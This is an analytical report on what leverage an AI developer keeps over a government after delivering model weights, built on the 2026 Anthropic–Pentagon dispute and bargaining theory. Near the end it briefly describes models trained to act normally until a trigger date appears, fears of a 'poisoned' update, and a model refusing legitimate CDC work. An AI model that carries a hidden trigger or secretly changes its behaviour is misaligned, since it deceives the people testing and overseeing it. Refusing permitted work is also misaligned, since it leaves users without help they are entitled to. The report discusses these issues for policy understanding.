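# Model updates and engineering support as a source of developer bargaining power over governments

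## What does a government hold when it has a model's weights?

An AI developer that supplies a model to a government can run the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, or it can give the government a copy. The copy consists of the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. But the government may still want things it cannot easily get elsewhere, mainly newer versions of the model and help from the engineers who built it. The developer's leverage is how much worse off the government would be with its best alternative if the developer stopped providing this support.

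This question became practical in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, fell out with Anthropic over what the military could use its Claude models for. Governments have argued for decades with suppliers of aircraft and software over spare parts and technicians. With an AI model, it is less clear what the customer still has when the supplier ends its support.

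### Weights and what running them takes

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts a user's text into short pieces and turns each piece into numbers. The calculation combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every piece that might come next. The software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets the weights, and using the model doesn't change them, so the thousandth user gets the same model as the first.

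A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model is harder, because the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory at once to reach a useful speed. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone require thirteen chips, and the text that users are working on takes up additional memory. An agency with thousands of users needs many times that number of chips.

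The weights file also cannot be used without serving software, which runs the model's calculations in the exact order required, spreads them across the chips and queues requests. This software is usually public for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Developers of closed models tend to have their own, so a usable handover includes that software as well as the weights.

An intelligence analyst also needs the model connected to databases, image feeds and other tools, because a bare model only takes in a prompt and gives back an answer. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the contractor Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. The military used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, according to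 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese account of BBC reporting. The connections were part of the platform, so someone holding only Claude's weights would have had none of them.

A model can run without contacting its developer. The calculation uses the prompt, the weights and whatever data the operator connects, all of which can be kept on an isolated network. A developer could write serving software that stops working unless someone renews a key, but the key would lock only the software, which a customer that controls the machine could try to replace. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two suits against the Pentagon, states that deployed Claude models are static and cannot degrade or change on their own.

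Nobody can patch a model the way a software company patches a word processor. To give a customer a better Claude, Anthropic has to train a new set of weights, which completely replaces the old set. A customer can alter its own copy somewhat by fine-tuning, a small-scale form of further training. Otherwise, if the developer stops supplying new weights, the customer's model stays as capable as it was on the day of delivery.

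Developers train restrictions into their models, and a copy of the weights includes them. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company's other suit, the federal appeals court in Washington noted that Anthropic had disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of written principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. The judges added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A government with the weights can therefore give the model any request, but it cannot count on getting the work done,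 and the people who best know why a request fails work for the developer.

### Three arrangements of custody

Developers keep the most control when they sell access over the internet. The weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the government's staff send requests and receive answers. The developer can cut off one customer or all of them, and can replace the model with a new version without asking. It can also see what customers do, within the contract's limits. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity the company considers harmful, and that sometimes intervene.

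A developer that controls access to a model can also be ordered to shut it off. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model, citing security concerns, according to PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026). Customers can also leave at any time. On February 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, blocked its staff's access to Claude with immediate effect. But a customer without the weights can't keep running the model after losing access.

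The Pentagon used a different arrangement, in which a cloud or software contractor hosts a copy of the model inside a government network. This is how a model gets onto a closed network, which is cut off from the internet and the developer. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That June, Anthropic said access was limited to people who work in classified environments (Washington Times, 2025).

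Here only the contractor and the government can shut the model off. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" once a model was in place, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), and the district court agreed that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down the deployed copies. Anthropic cannot watch them either. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot interfere with the model's answers. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train and provide a new version, and the Pentagon has to approve it before use.

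The contractor holds the weights under an agreement with the developer while serving a government that may be at odds with that developer. If the developer ended the agreement, the contractor would have to choose between breaching it and switching off a system that soldiers rely on. This gives the developer an indirect way to get the system switched off, though how well it would work is uncertain. Contractors did not face this choice in 2026, because the government was telling them to drop Claude.

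A government has the most control when its copy of the model is on its own machine, as with OpenAI's model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons centre. The government's administrators decide when the model runs, who sees the records and whether to install a new version. The developer's employees may still visit to install or repair things, but they learn only what the government allows about how the model is used. If they aren't invited, the developer may not know whether the model is still running.

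Any state with the hardware can hold and run an open-weight model, since nobody has to agree to deliver it. The Pentagon now uses some of these models. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, named Nvidia's Nemotron among the models the Pentagon had turned to by October 2026, alongside those of xAI, OpenAI and Google.

### The right to use a copy and the ability to use it

Custody of a model's weights determines what a government can do with the model, but contracts and statutes determine what it is allowed to do. A government might therefore be able to use a model in ways it has no right to, or have a right to uses it can't carry out because it lacks custody.

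Anthropic's usage policy is the clearest example of a government being permitted to do less with a model than it is able to do. The version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system picks and attacks targets without a human decision. The district court called this policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the model's training might or might not have prevented this, and Anthropic would have learned of the use only if someone disclosed it.

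A developer that did find out could sue or end the contract, but US law offers it little help in stopping the use. A copyright owner whose work the federal government has used without permission can claim compensation in a special court but cannot get an order to stop the use, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. A government can also try to use the law to force a developer to grant it wider rights. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

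A government can also remain able to run a model after it loses the right to use it. On March 5, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. The copies of Claude in those systems still worked as they had the week before.

Contract terms still matter once the weights are inside the network, because a large organisation with lawyers and contractors does not simply ignore what it has signed, even if nobody outside can check. The Pentagon fought hard to remove two clauses that Anthropic could not police. According to the appeals court's opinion, this was partly because a disagreement over whether the clauses barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

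### The Anthropic dispute and its limits as evidence

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop those as well, and Anthropic replied publicly that it could not "in good conscience" do so. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a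 formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. The official letter reached the company on March 4. Two courts have since ruled in opposite directions, and in October Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the case it lost, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Early that month, a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) revealed that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The BBC's sources, as relayed by 吳, put the last use at the beginning of October, about a month after the phase-out deadline.

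The Pentagon's use of Claude is the closest recent case to a test of what a developer can still bargain with after delivery, but it is an imperfect one. The Pentagon got Claude through partner platforms. As in a handover of weights, Anthropic could no longer reach the copies. But contractors hosted the model, and the government did not have a copy free of any agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic refused a contract term but never tried to use new model versions as leverage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help move the Pentagon off Claude if officials preferred another vendor, so we don't know what a threat to withhold the next model would have achieved. And because the government chose to remove Claude, the dispute provides no example of a state running a frozen model for years against its developer's wishes.

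Some of the government's conduct still suggests that a government with the weights, the computers and the connections can want more from the developer. It had working copies of Claude throughout the phase-out, yet Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful in that period. In April, within weeks of the ban, senior White House officials were discussing possible collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, which the government could not get from its copies of older Claude models. The same month, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after "the models, or updates to them" reached the Pentagon. The judges were asking about the risk of sabotage, but their wording allowed for further deliveries, for which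 the Pentagon would still need Anthropic.

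## Why might a customer that already has the model still need its developer?

A government that already has a model may still depend on its developer for new versions and engineering help. Economists have long studied this kind of dependence in other trades, such as printing, mining and car-making. They usually start by asking what would happen to each side if there were no deal.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can both gain by cooperating. He fixed how well off each would be if they didn't cooperate, then measured every possible deal from that starting point. A buyer who would be almost as well off without a deal has little to gain from one and won't pay much for it.

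### What the government would lose

If a developer stopped supplying new versions, a government that already had the model could keep running the frozen one, pay to move to a rival's, or build its own. It would presumably choose whichever was best, and that is its outside option. The developer's leverage, L, can then be written as a formula:

L = V(new version) − the largest of these three values:

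- V(frozen model)
- V(rival's model) − switching cost
- V(government-built model) − cost of building it

V is the model's value to the government over some period, such as the next two years, before subtracting any payments to the developer. The formula is an illustration based on bargaining theory, and the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose the new version is worth 100 to the government and the frozen model it already has is worth 80. A rival's model is worth 97 after the rival's fee, but switching costs 10, which leaves 87. A government-built model would be worth 90 and cost 15, which leaves 75. The rival's model is the best alternative, so the government's loss from going without the new version, L, is 100 − 87 = 13. The government should give up no more than 13, in money or in restrictions on use, to keep getting new versions.

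If the switching cost falls to 2, perhaps because the agency has built its software to work with either model, the rival's model is worth 95 and L falls to 5. The developer loses more than half its leverage, even though its own model is no worse.

Improving a weaker alternative lowers L only if it overtakes the best one, which is the rival at 87. If the cost of the government-built model falls from 15 to 5, that option rises to 85 and L stays at 13. L also stays at 13 if fine-tuning raises the frozen model from 80 to 86, but a frozen model worth 90 would lower L to 10. A second-best alternative is still useful as insurance, because the government would need it if the rival also refused to supply.

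An official approval can change L as much as a technical advance can. When the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic peaked, Claude had until recently been the only language model authorised for classified projects, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*. xAI's Grok had been authorised only a few days earlier. In the example, a government with no authorised rival model would have to use the frozen model at 80, and L would be 20. Authorising the rival lowers L to 13 without anyone training a new model.

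### How the two sides divide the gain

L is the most a developer can get. Nash's bargaining model can be used to work out where below that limit the two sides would settle. It assumes that both are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, and it sets three conditions. The two sides never choose a deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. Nash proved that under these conditions the two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains.

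When the parties can pay each other in money, this means they gain equally. Suppose for now that the developer has nothing else at stake and can supply the new version at almost no extra cost. The two sides then have 13 to divide. An equal split gives each 6.5, and the product of their gains is 42.25, while a split of 10 and 3 gives a product of only 30. The government therefore pays 6.5 for the new version.

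Restrictions on use are harder to divide than money. Each of the two clauses in the Anthropic dispute, for instance, would be either in the contract or out of it. In the numerical example, if a clause ruled out uses worth 15 to the government, that loss would exceed L, and the government would do better to switch to the rival. It might accept a clause that ruled out uses worth 4 in order to get the new version. Nash's rule also covers trading restrictions for updates, but "equal gains" then has no clear meaning, because the two sides' gains have no common unit.

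The outside option also may not be the right point to measure from. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied parties who take turns making offers and who settle because delay leaves them worse off or because the talks might collapse. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. During such talks, a government is still running its frozen model, which is worth 80, and it gets the rival's 87 only if it walks out.

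The new version is worth 20 more to the government than the frozen model. The two sides split that gain equally, so the government pays 10 and ends up with 90. Its threat to switch to a rival isn't credible, because switching would leave it with only 87. If the switching cost falls to 2, switching would leave it with 95, so the developer has to cut its price to 5 to keep the government from leaving. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this reasoning, which predicts that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless a bargainer would otherwise take it. The prediction did well against the conventional method of measuring gains from the outside option, though bargaining between a government and its supplier is much messier than an experiment.

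On either account the developer cannot get more than L, but the accounts differ in how much the frozen model matters. If the parties measure their gains from the frozen model, raising its value from 80 to 84 lowers the price from 10 to 8, even though the rival is still the better alternative and L is still 13. A government that keeps its old model useful loses less by waiting, and this may get it better terms even if it would never choose to rely on that model for long.

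### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Most of the leverage in the example comes from the government's own investment. Before the government installed either model, both would have needed similar set-up work, and the developer's model was ahead by only 3. Then the government connected that model to its databases, trained its staff on it and put it through security approval. It would have to do all this again for a rival, at a cost of 10, so the lead is now 13. This creates a danger economists call hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other uses this to demand better terms.

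Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained hold-up with the example of a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to change customers. The owner therefore risks losing almost $2,000 a day. The publisher is also at risk if it has no other press at hand, because the owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more. Klein and colleagues credit the economist Oliver Williamson with an earlier account of such "ex post small numbers opportunism", which is possible because a buyer with many potential suppliers before it signs a contract may have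 very few afterwards.

The developer can also be in the weaker position. A specialised model such as Claude Gov has few possible buyers, so once a developer has paid to build one, the government can press it to accept less than it expected.

The press owner's strongest threat is to take the press away. Klein and colleagues consider this threat credible even when removing the press would be illegal, because the newspaper would suffer immediately. A developer that has handed over its weights cannot make that threat and can only refuse to provide the next model. The customer's loss may then start small and grow as its model falls behind newer ones.

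How much a delay hurts depends on the customer. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because books are less urgent and presses anywhere in the country can print them. A government is like a book publisher if it can manage for another year with last year's model. It is more like a newspaper if an adversary has just obtained a better model, or if the model develops a fault that only the developer's engineers can repair.

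Customers that fear hold-up can keep a standby supplier or make the product themselves, and some have done so because they worried about future versions. The economist Raymond Vernon wrote in *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?* (1993) that IBM and Texas Instruments made many of their electronic components within their own networks. Many observers thought a major reason was fear that rivals would keep the most advanced components for their own products.

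A government could try to secure future versions in the original contract, but nobody can say in 2026 exactly what a model should be able to do in 2028. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish between specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out. They define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. A government with the weights has much of the residual control in practice, since it can use its copy in ways the contract never mentions. But the developer still decides what to train the next model for, which requests it should refuse and when it is ready. Even if the contract promised every new version, the developer could deliver one late or poorly suited to the government's work, and the government would find it hard to prove a breach.

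The government could get control of the next version too by taking over the developer. Grossman and Hart object that when one party buys residual rights, the other loses them, so a takeover makes sense only if the buyer's management gains more from the added control than the seller's management loses. With AI, the loss could be large, because the government would be buying the company for the future work of people who had just lost control over that work.

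### Would the developer really stop?

A developer's threat to stop supplying new versions works only if the government believes it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes bargainers as watching and interpreting each other, each considering the expectations its own actions create. A government watching a developer this way will notice that stopping would also hurt the developer, which would lose revenue, its influence over how the government uses AI, and perhaps some standing with other buyers.

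In the example, suppose that these losses come to 5, not counting the lost payment for the new version. A deal then saves the government 13 and the developer 5, a total of 18. If the two sides measure from the government's best alternative and split the gain equally, each gains 9. The government therefore pays the developer 4, so the government gains 13 − 4 and the developer gains 5 + 4. If the developer had nothing else to lose, it would receive 6.5. Under an equal split, the payment is half the difference between what the two sides would lose without a deal. If the switching cost also fell to 2, each side would lose 5 and the developer would supply the new version for free.

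Anthropic had little revenue at stake in its Pentagon contract. Understanding AI put the company's projected 2026 revenue at $18 billion, ninety times the contract's maximum value, and judged that Anthropic could easily afford to walk away. A refusal can also improve a company's standing. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, argue that companies like Anthropic should posture to win the confidence of consumers and buyers, but that the public should not mistake this for acting in the public interest. If a refusal brought the developer in the example new business worth 2, its loss would fall from 5 to 3 and the government would have to pay 5 instead of 4.

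The government can also increase the developer's loss from refusing. According to Understanding AI, the Pentagon's leverage came from the supply-chain risk designation, which could force other companies to choose between Anthropic and federal business. Suppose a threat like this raises the developer's loss from 5 to 20. The payment becomes −3.5, so the developer supplies the new version and also gives up something worth 3.5, such as a restriction on use. This threat also has to be credible, and carrying it out could hurt the government, which would lose a supplier. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) took the dispute as a sign of how far the Trump administration would go to make technology companies comply. Anthropic refused anyway, so it either expected a smaller loss or put a very high value on the two clauses.

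Even a developer with little to lose has trouble making a threat to withhold the model credible. Suppose the government rejects the price of 4 and offers 1. The developer must now choose between 1 and nothing, so if supplying the model costs almost nothing, it does better to accept. A government that foresees this will not take the threat seriously unless the developer has some other reason to refuse. The developer may object on principle to what the government wants to do, or have made a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It may also expect that giving in once would weaken its position in later negotiations.

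### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of how such bargaining power changes over time is the "obsolescing bargain", which Raymond Vernon described in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. It concerns multinational companies that invest in foreign countries, especially in mines and oil fields. Eden, Lenway and Schuler set out the steps in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). At first the company has the advantage, because it can invest elsewhere and knows how to extract the resource, so the government offers it good terms. Once the company has invested, it can't easily withdraw its assets, which gives the government leverage. The government also needs the company less as local firms learn the technology. It then demands more, from higher taxes up to complete expropriation. Eden's review of Vernon's books, *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000),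 describes the government at this stage as asking what the company has done for it lately.

The theory predicts that an AI developer loses power after handing over its model's weights. For the model already delivered, this could happen faster than it did in mining. A government that seizes a mine needs people who can run it and must keep paying to dig. Once a model is installed with its serving software and connections, the government can go straight on using it.

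But having a copy of the model gives a government little leverage over its developer. A company that loses a mine can no longer sell the copper, whereas a developer still has the weights and can sell the same model to other customers. The government needs other leverage, such as the developer's other contracts or its right to do business in the country. A developer's home government has plenty of this. In his last book (1998), Vernon suggested that multinationals' home governments were also demanding more of them, which Eden compares to the obsolescing bargain.

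The theory has a mixed record even in mining. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and received nothing. By 2004, Eden and colleagues reported, most scholars of international business thought the theory was no longer useful, since bargains had seldom become obsolete in practice.

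The theory did worse in manufacturing because changing technology could protect a company's bargaining power, which matters for AI. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries, measuring bargaining success by the share of each subsidiary that the parent company owned. It found no built-in tendency for companies to lose power over time. Power might shift to the government where the technology was mature, but where it kept changing, the shift would be very slow and the company could even gain power. In the Mexican car industry, foreign manufacturers grew stronger after they arrived, partly because they could promise more technology. Vernon had allowed for this in 1971, writing that companies recovered their initial advantages when their industry's technology became more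 demanding. Oil companies later regained some power when drilling moved into deep water.

Once a model is delivered, the government can use it without the developer's consent, much like the mine in Vernon's argument. Supplying new versions is more like the manufacturing that Kobrin studied. Because AI is changing quickly, the evidence from manufacturing seems at first to favour the developer.

However, that evidence mostly compares a company with the country where it invests, and an AI developer also has to stay ahead of its rivals. Suppose that a year later the new version in the example is worth 120, the rival's model 117 and the frozen model still 80. The government would now lose 40 by giving up new models, instead of 20. But the rival's model is worth 107 after a switching cost of 10, so L is still 13. Rapid progress makes the government more dependent on having some developer, but it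 becomes more dependent on this one only if this one pulls ahead of its rivals. In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982), Fagre and Wells found that competition from other companies, as well as the level of a company's technology, appeared to affect how much of a subsidiary it was allowed to own.

Rival developers are less help to governments outside the United States and China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), those two countries produce all fifty of the top-ranked models and hold about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. A European ministry that falls out with one American developer can go to another. But if the American government cuts off supply, switching to another American company may not help, and the ministry's best alternative could be a Chinese model or the model it already has, without further updates.

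## How do new versions and fixes reach a government's closed network?

When a developer replaces a model that it sells over the internet, customers get the new version with their next request. On a closed network, somebody has to bring in the new weights, and several organisations have to agree before an analyst can use them. A developer can bargain only with versions that it can deliver and that the government is willing to let in, so its bargaining power depends partly on who can delay a delivery.

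The 2026 lawsuits revealed an unusual amount about how new versions of Claude reached the Pentagon. Anthropic trained a new model and gave it to a cloud provider or contractor. The provider and the Pentagon tested it, and once the Pentagon approved it, it replaced the old model.

### The route from training to use

Training begins with pretraining, a long run in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, and a government version may need post-training of its own. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court in April, the company trained its Claude Gov models to handle classified material, which the commercial versions may refuse to work with. When a better commercial model goes on sale, a government may therefore still have to wait for a version it can use.

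The developer decides when to train a new version. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January. He wanted time to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by then, but any government counting on the new model would have had to wait, even if it held a copy of the old weights.

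Anthropic's part in the delivery is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this undisputed when she decided one of the company's two suits on August 27. The developer can refuse to hand over the file. The contractor can also cause delay, since a larger model may need more chips than the contractor has installed, and its staff have to adapt the platform. The government can stop the contractor from accepting the model. After designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, the Pentagon barred its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

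Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises this work, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. If testers found that a new version refused to summarise intercepted messages about chemical weapons, the Pentagon could keep that version off its network but could not produce a better one. It would report the problem to Anthropic, which would decide whether to retrain the model.

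The government alone decides whether to approve a model for use, and Lin noted that the Pentagon did not dispute that it controls when future Anthropic models go into service. Some approvals apply more to the company or its service than to a particular model. For example, a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A supplier that already has this clearance doesn't have to earn it again for every version, but each new model still has to pass its own tests.

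Finally, the contractor loads the new weights and connects the platform's other software to them. Instructions that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one, so a cautious operator runs both for a while and keeps the old weights in case it has to switch back. The government can also keep running the old model for as long as it likes.

### The Pentagon's 30-day deadline

In the AI strategy he issued on January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to arrange with its vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a main criterion for future model purchases.

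The Pentagon cannot meet such a deadline just by hurrying its own officials. Suppose a developer takes 40 days after a public release to prepare a government version, the contractor takes 10 to install it, and testing and approval take another 30. The model then goes into use on day 80. If the developer releases a version every 90 days, the government gets each one only ten days before its successor comes out. Even if the Pentagon skipped testing and approval, it would have to wait until day 50. To meet the deadline, the developer has to start on the government version before the public launch, which only the developer can decide to do.

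The deadline also helps the developer's bargaining position. By treating a two-month-old model as late, a buyer shows its suppliers how much it wants the next one. The buyer also needs several deliveries a year, and the developer could refuse any of them unless a contract requires it to deliver. In the same strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He was asking developers for more frequent help while trying to remove their say over how the military used their models.

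A laboratory that has its own copy of a model deals with fewer parties, but it still needs new versions delivered. In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced plans to install one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Microsoft would help install it, and scientists from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, where a newer model can't replace the first until somebody brings in its weights and the laboratory accepts them.

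OpenAI released GPT-5, its successor to the o-series, in August 2025. It is unclear whether Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, received it or any later model. The deployment is therefore good evidence that a developer will put its weights on a government's classified machine, but poor evidence of how well regular updates work.

### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon's technical case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum and was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He made several claims about what the company could do to Claude, and they had different outcomes in court.

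His most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". Michael repeated this in a March 17 declaration to Lin's court, calling it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off the model before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin found that the government had no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means of interfering. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach deployed models, and she treated this as a concession. By then the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

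Michael also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. This can happen on an internet service, where a developer may change a model without changing its name. But Anthropic cannot introduce data into a copy it cannot reach, and Lin found that deployed models are static and are replaced rather than patched, which rules out this kind of drift. A frozen model may become less useful as the world changes, but that is a different problem, caused by a lack of updates.

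The government maintained its claim about hidden changes. Michael had written that AI models are opaque, so a new one might contain a modification by the vendor that the Pentagon had not approved and would struggle to detect. By the summer, the government's case before Lin depended on the possibility that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin was unpersuaded. The Pentagon tested every model on the kinds of tasks planned for it and had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. It had also been auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

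The D.C. Circuit worried more about new versions. In its April 8 order, it observed that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. This was one of its reasons for not making the military prolong its dealings with Anthropic during the case. In the same order, the judges asked about Anthropic's influence before and after delivery.

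Anthropic answered that, in practice, it could influence a model's operation only before deployment. Michael had meanwhile filed another declaration, which listed ways the company could also affect its models after delivery and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company replied that these engineers could access a deployed model only if the Pentagon allowed it, and that they would then work under Pentagon oversight.

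At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In his majority opinion in September, Katsas responded to Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch. He wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

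Lin ruled for Anthropic and the appeals court ruled against it, under different statutes, but both traced the company's influence to its training of new versions. They disagreed about whether this made Anthropic a security risk, and much of that disagreement depends on how far one trusts testing. Lin was right that the Pentagon had produced no evidence against its own tests. But testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model will receive in use. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a particular cue, such as a date, appears in the prompt. Testers who never tried the cue would miss the behavior, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

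The 30-day deadline leaves less time to look for hidden changes. But a government that fears them would have the same reason to fear them in a rival developer's model. It can avoid outside developers' new versions only by keeping its frozen model or training its own.

### What the developer builds in before delivery

After handing over a model, the developer can still decide how to train the next version and whether to supply it. Refusals are the clearest example of what it can control through training. On the Pentagon's network, Anthropic could not use its monitor or enforce its usage policy by technical means, but the behaviour it had trained into Claude was part of the weights and worked the same there as anywhere else.

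A developer creates a refusal during post-training by rewarding the model for declining certain requests. This changes the weights so that a refusal becomes the most probable reply to similar requests. An administrator can't remove the refusal by deleting a forbidden subject from a list, because the weights that produce it also help produce every other answer. The boundary is also imprecise, so a model trained not to help make a biological weapon may refuse to help a public health official who is studying an outbreak.

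When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025, Anthropic helped fix them, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent. A similar fault on a closed network could take much longer to fix. Anthropic cannot see the prompts there, so the Pentagon would first have to tell it about the problem. If the fix was a new version, it would then have to be delivered, tested and approved.

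The developer can also use training to remove refusals. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when given classified documents. For a government customer, this may be one of the most valuable parts of a new version.

The government decides whether to install a new version, which limits how many restrictions a developer can add through updates. In the earlier example, the frozen model was worth 80 to the government and the new version 100. If the developer trained the new version to refuse work worth 25, it would be worth only 75, and the government would do better to keep the old model. A developer can add restrictions without losing the customer only while the new version remains better than every alternative. The developer may also be able to add some restrictions that the testers don't notice, but if the government found out, it would have good reason to distrust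 the next delivery.

### Which faults the holder can fix

Many complaints about a model don't require new weights. The table sorts common faults by the repair they are likely to need.

| Fault | Likely repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports come out in the wrong format | Change the standing instructions | The holder |
| A separate filter blocks harmless requests | Adjust or replace the filter | Whoever runs the filter |
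| The model lacks recent facts or loses its link to a database | Add documents or repair the connected software | The holder or its contractor |
| The model does badly at one narrow task | Fine-tune it on examples | A holder with access to the weights |
| The model reasons badly across many tasks | Train a new version | Usually only the developer |

Standing instructions are text that the operator puts before every user's prompt. The operator might use them to tell the model to write in a certain format, or to explain that its users are intelligence analysts with a legitimate reason to ask about weapons. Such an explanation sometimes stops the model from refusing, because it has learned to take context into account, but it won't reliably remove a refusal that the developer trained in deliberately.

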